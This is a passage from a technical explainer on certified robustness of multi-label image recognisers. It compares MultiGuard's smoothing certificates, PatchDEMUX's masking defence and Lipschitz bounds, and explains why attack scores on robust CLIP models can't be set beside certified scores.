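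To remove both correct labels from the top two, the attacker has to bring both "car" and "boat" level with or above "person" and "dog". But "person" and "dog" share at least 61%, so one of them keeps at least 30.5%. "Car" and "boat" share at most 39%, so the weaker of them gets at most 19.5%. At least one correct label must therefore stay in the top two. A certificate that handles the labels separately can't guarantee that either one stays, since each, considered alone, could fall to 13%.

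Certifying each label separately is too pessimistic. It finds the worst altered image for each label and adds up the results, but a real attacker has to use one image against all the labels. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about any model that produces many outputs from one input. On a network that classifies the items in a graph, its method raised the average number of changes that could be certified from 7 to 351. That gain depended on each change affecting only nearby items, which isn't true of a network that uses the whole photograph to predict each label.

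On PASCAL VOC 2007, with k′ = 1, k = 3, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.5, the certified scores in per cent were:

| Certificate | P@3 | R@3 | F1@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label separately | 24.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| MultiGuard without groups | 23.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| MultiGuard | 31.3 | 66.4 | 42.6 |

The first row uses an earlier method that Wang, Jia and colleagues describe in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. All of MultiGuard's advantage over it comes from the groups. A precision of 31.3% means that 0.94 correct labels per image are certain to remain, out of an average of about 1.4.

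Jia and colleagues plot the results for other radii, and for MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, without listing the values. MultiGuard also beat the separate certificates on those two datasets, where it returned ten labels per image. Taking more labels from each noisy copy raised the scores when there was no attack but made them fall faster as R grew.

The group guarantee doesn't identify which label stays. In the example it could be "dog", so a car steered by the recogniser could still miss the person. A tester can apply the theorem to "person" alone, but then loses the benefit of treating the labels as a group.

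### Certifying against a patch

PatchDEMUX deals with an attacker who may change every pixel in one region to any value, as a printed sticker could. The main tests assume a patch that covers about 2% of the image. Jacob and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and protect each answer with an existing single-label defence. They chose PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image behind masks. Its masks, 36 in these tests, are large enough and close enough together that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the assumed size. For the label "dog", it works like this:

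1. Apply each mask in turn and ask whether there is a dog. If the answer is always the same, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave the minority answer and add every mask to it as a second one. If the answer never changes, return that minority answer.
3. If no minority mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

To certify the label, the tester checks all 666 single masks and pairs of masks on the unaltered image. If the recogniser is right about the dog every time, no patch can change the final answer. One of the masks hides the patch completely, leaving the same picture as a masked copy of the original. The recogniser therefore gives the right answer under that mask in the first round, and still gives it when any second mask is added. A wrong minority answer is rejected, because adding the mask that hides the patch brings back the right one.

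Counting the certified labels gives a minimum number of correct labels found and a maximum number of mistakes, which are used to calculate certified precision and recall. Taking the patch's location into account tightens the bound. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a patch in the bottom left corner of a picture could hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels is certified by itself, so counting certified labels gives a recall of 0. But one patch can't be in both places, so at least one label remains and recall is at least 1/3. The algorithm counts the vulnerable labels at every location and takes the highest count.

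The table gives average precision in per cent. Jacob and colleagues pool the decisions on all labels, then average the precision over recall levels from 25% upwards, so these figures are not mAP.

| Setting | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| PatchDEMUX, no attack | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| Certified, each label separately | 41.8 | 54.9 |
| Certified, using location | 44.9 | 56.0 |

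The guarantee is strong for the labels the recogniser predicts with the most confidence and weak for the rest. On MS-COCO, certified precision is 95.7% at a recall of 25%, 56.0% at 50% and 26.4% at 75%. Even the version that uses location is somewhat pessimistic, because it combines the worst place for hiding labels with the worst place for adding false ones, even when these differ. Against an attacker who only wants to hide labels, the certified figure is 46.0%.

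Small objects cause much of the loss. A mask that covers a distant bicycle makes the recogniser miss it, so the certificate fails even if no patch could fool the defence. Saxena and Verma found the same problem on traffic signs, where one mask can hide the symbol that distinguishes two signs, and they reduced it by training on masked images. Similar training added six or seven points to PatchDEMUX's certified scores on MS-COCO. Without this training, the certified score using location was 51.2% for a patch covering 0.5% of the image, 38.0% at 2% and 19.7% at 8%.

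The defence is also slow. The median time per image rose from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds with 36 masks. With 16 masks it was 1.9 seconds, and average precision fell by at most two points.

Jacob and colleagues consider it unnecessary to test existing attacks, since the guarantee covers all of them. Testing is unnecessary for the lower bound, but without it the only upper bound is the score without an attack. On MS-COCO, the score against the best possible patch could be anywhere from 44.9% to 85.3%, and a good patch attack would lower the top of that range.

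### Why CW-100 scores don't fit beside these

MultiGuard's certified F1@3 of 42.6% is higher than the 37.0% that UCAT, the best of the robust CLIP models by this score, kept under CW-100 at 1/255. A certified score is a lower bound and a score under attack is an upper bound, so the first can be higher only if the two measure different quantities. MultiGuard's score is for a noise-smoothed recogniser on PASCAL VOC, while UCAT's is for an unsmoothed CLIP model on MS-COCO.

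The limits on the attacker differ too. On a 224 by 224 colour image, CW-100 at 1/255 can change the image by an L2 length of about 1.5, three times MultiGuard's limit of 0.5, but unlike an L2 attacker, it can't change any single pixel value by much. A patch covering 2% of such an image can change those pixels completely but leaves the rest untouched. So a model could do well against any one of these attackers and badly against the others.

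PatchDEMUX appears to be the newest certified defence for multi-label recognisers. Later methods such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which lets the noise level vary between images, and *MRCert* (2026), another masking defence, certify one label per image. PatchDEMUX can in principle use any certified single-label patch defence, so improvements to those defences should also improve PatchDEMUX.

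A network's robustness can be certified without noise or masks if there is a known limit, L, on how fast its outputs can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, gives the certified radius as M / (L√2), where M is the gap between the correct logit and the highest other one. The Carlini-Wagner loss targets the same gap. The formula assumes one correct label, but the same limit applies to the gap between any two logits. If L is 1 and the lowest correct logit is 3.5 above the highest wrong one, no change to the image shorter than about 2.5 can put a wrong label ahead of a correct one. On an ordinary network L is unknown or very large, so a large gap does not guarantee robustness.

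A matched comparison would apply both the certificate and the attack to the same smoothed model. Ordinary CLIP models are not trained on heavy noise, but placing a denoising network in front of the recogniser can help. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* also uses this technique. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2026) instead adapts the prompts and the image side of medical models, and reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods.

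Both tests would also need the same images, the same list length and the same L2 limit. A limit of 0.5 would be the easiest to certify. A limit of 1.52 would cover every change CW-100 is allowed to make at 1/255, but the single-label formula cannot certify a limit that large with 1,000 copies and a σ of 0.5. The attack would have to average its gradient over noisy copies of each image, as attacks on other randomised defences do. With 20 copies per step, it would take 20 times as much computation as an ordinary CW-100 run.

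The tester could then compare the two results image by image. If the attack leaves fewer correct labels than the certificate guarantees, the code has a bug or the noise sample was unlucky. If it leaves more, a better attack might remove more labels, or a tighter proof might guarantee more. If the numbers are equal, no stronger attack within the limit can remove another label from that image, unless the certificate is wrong, which is rare.
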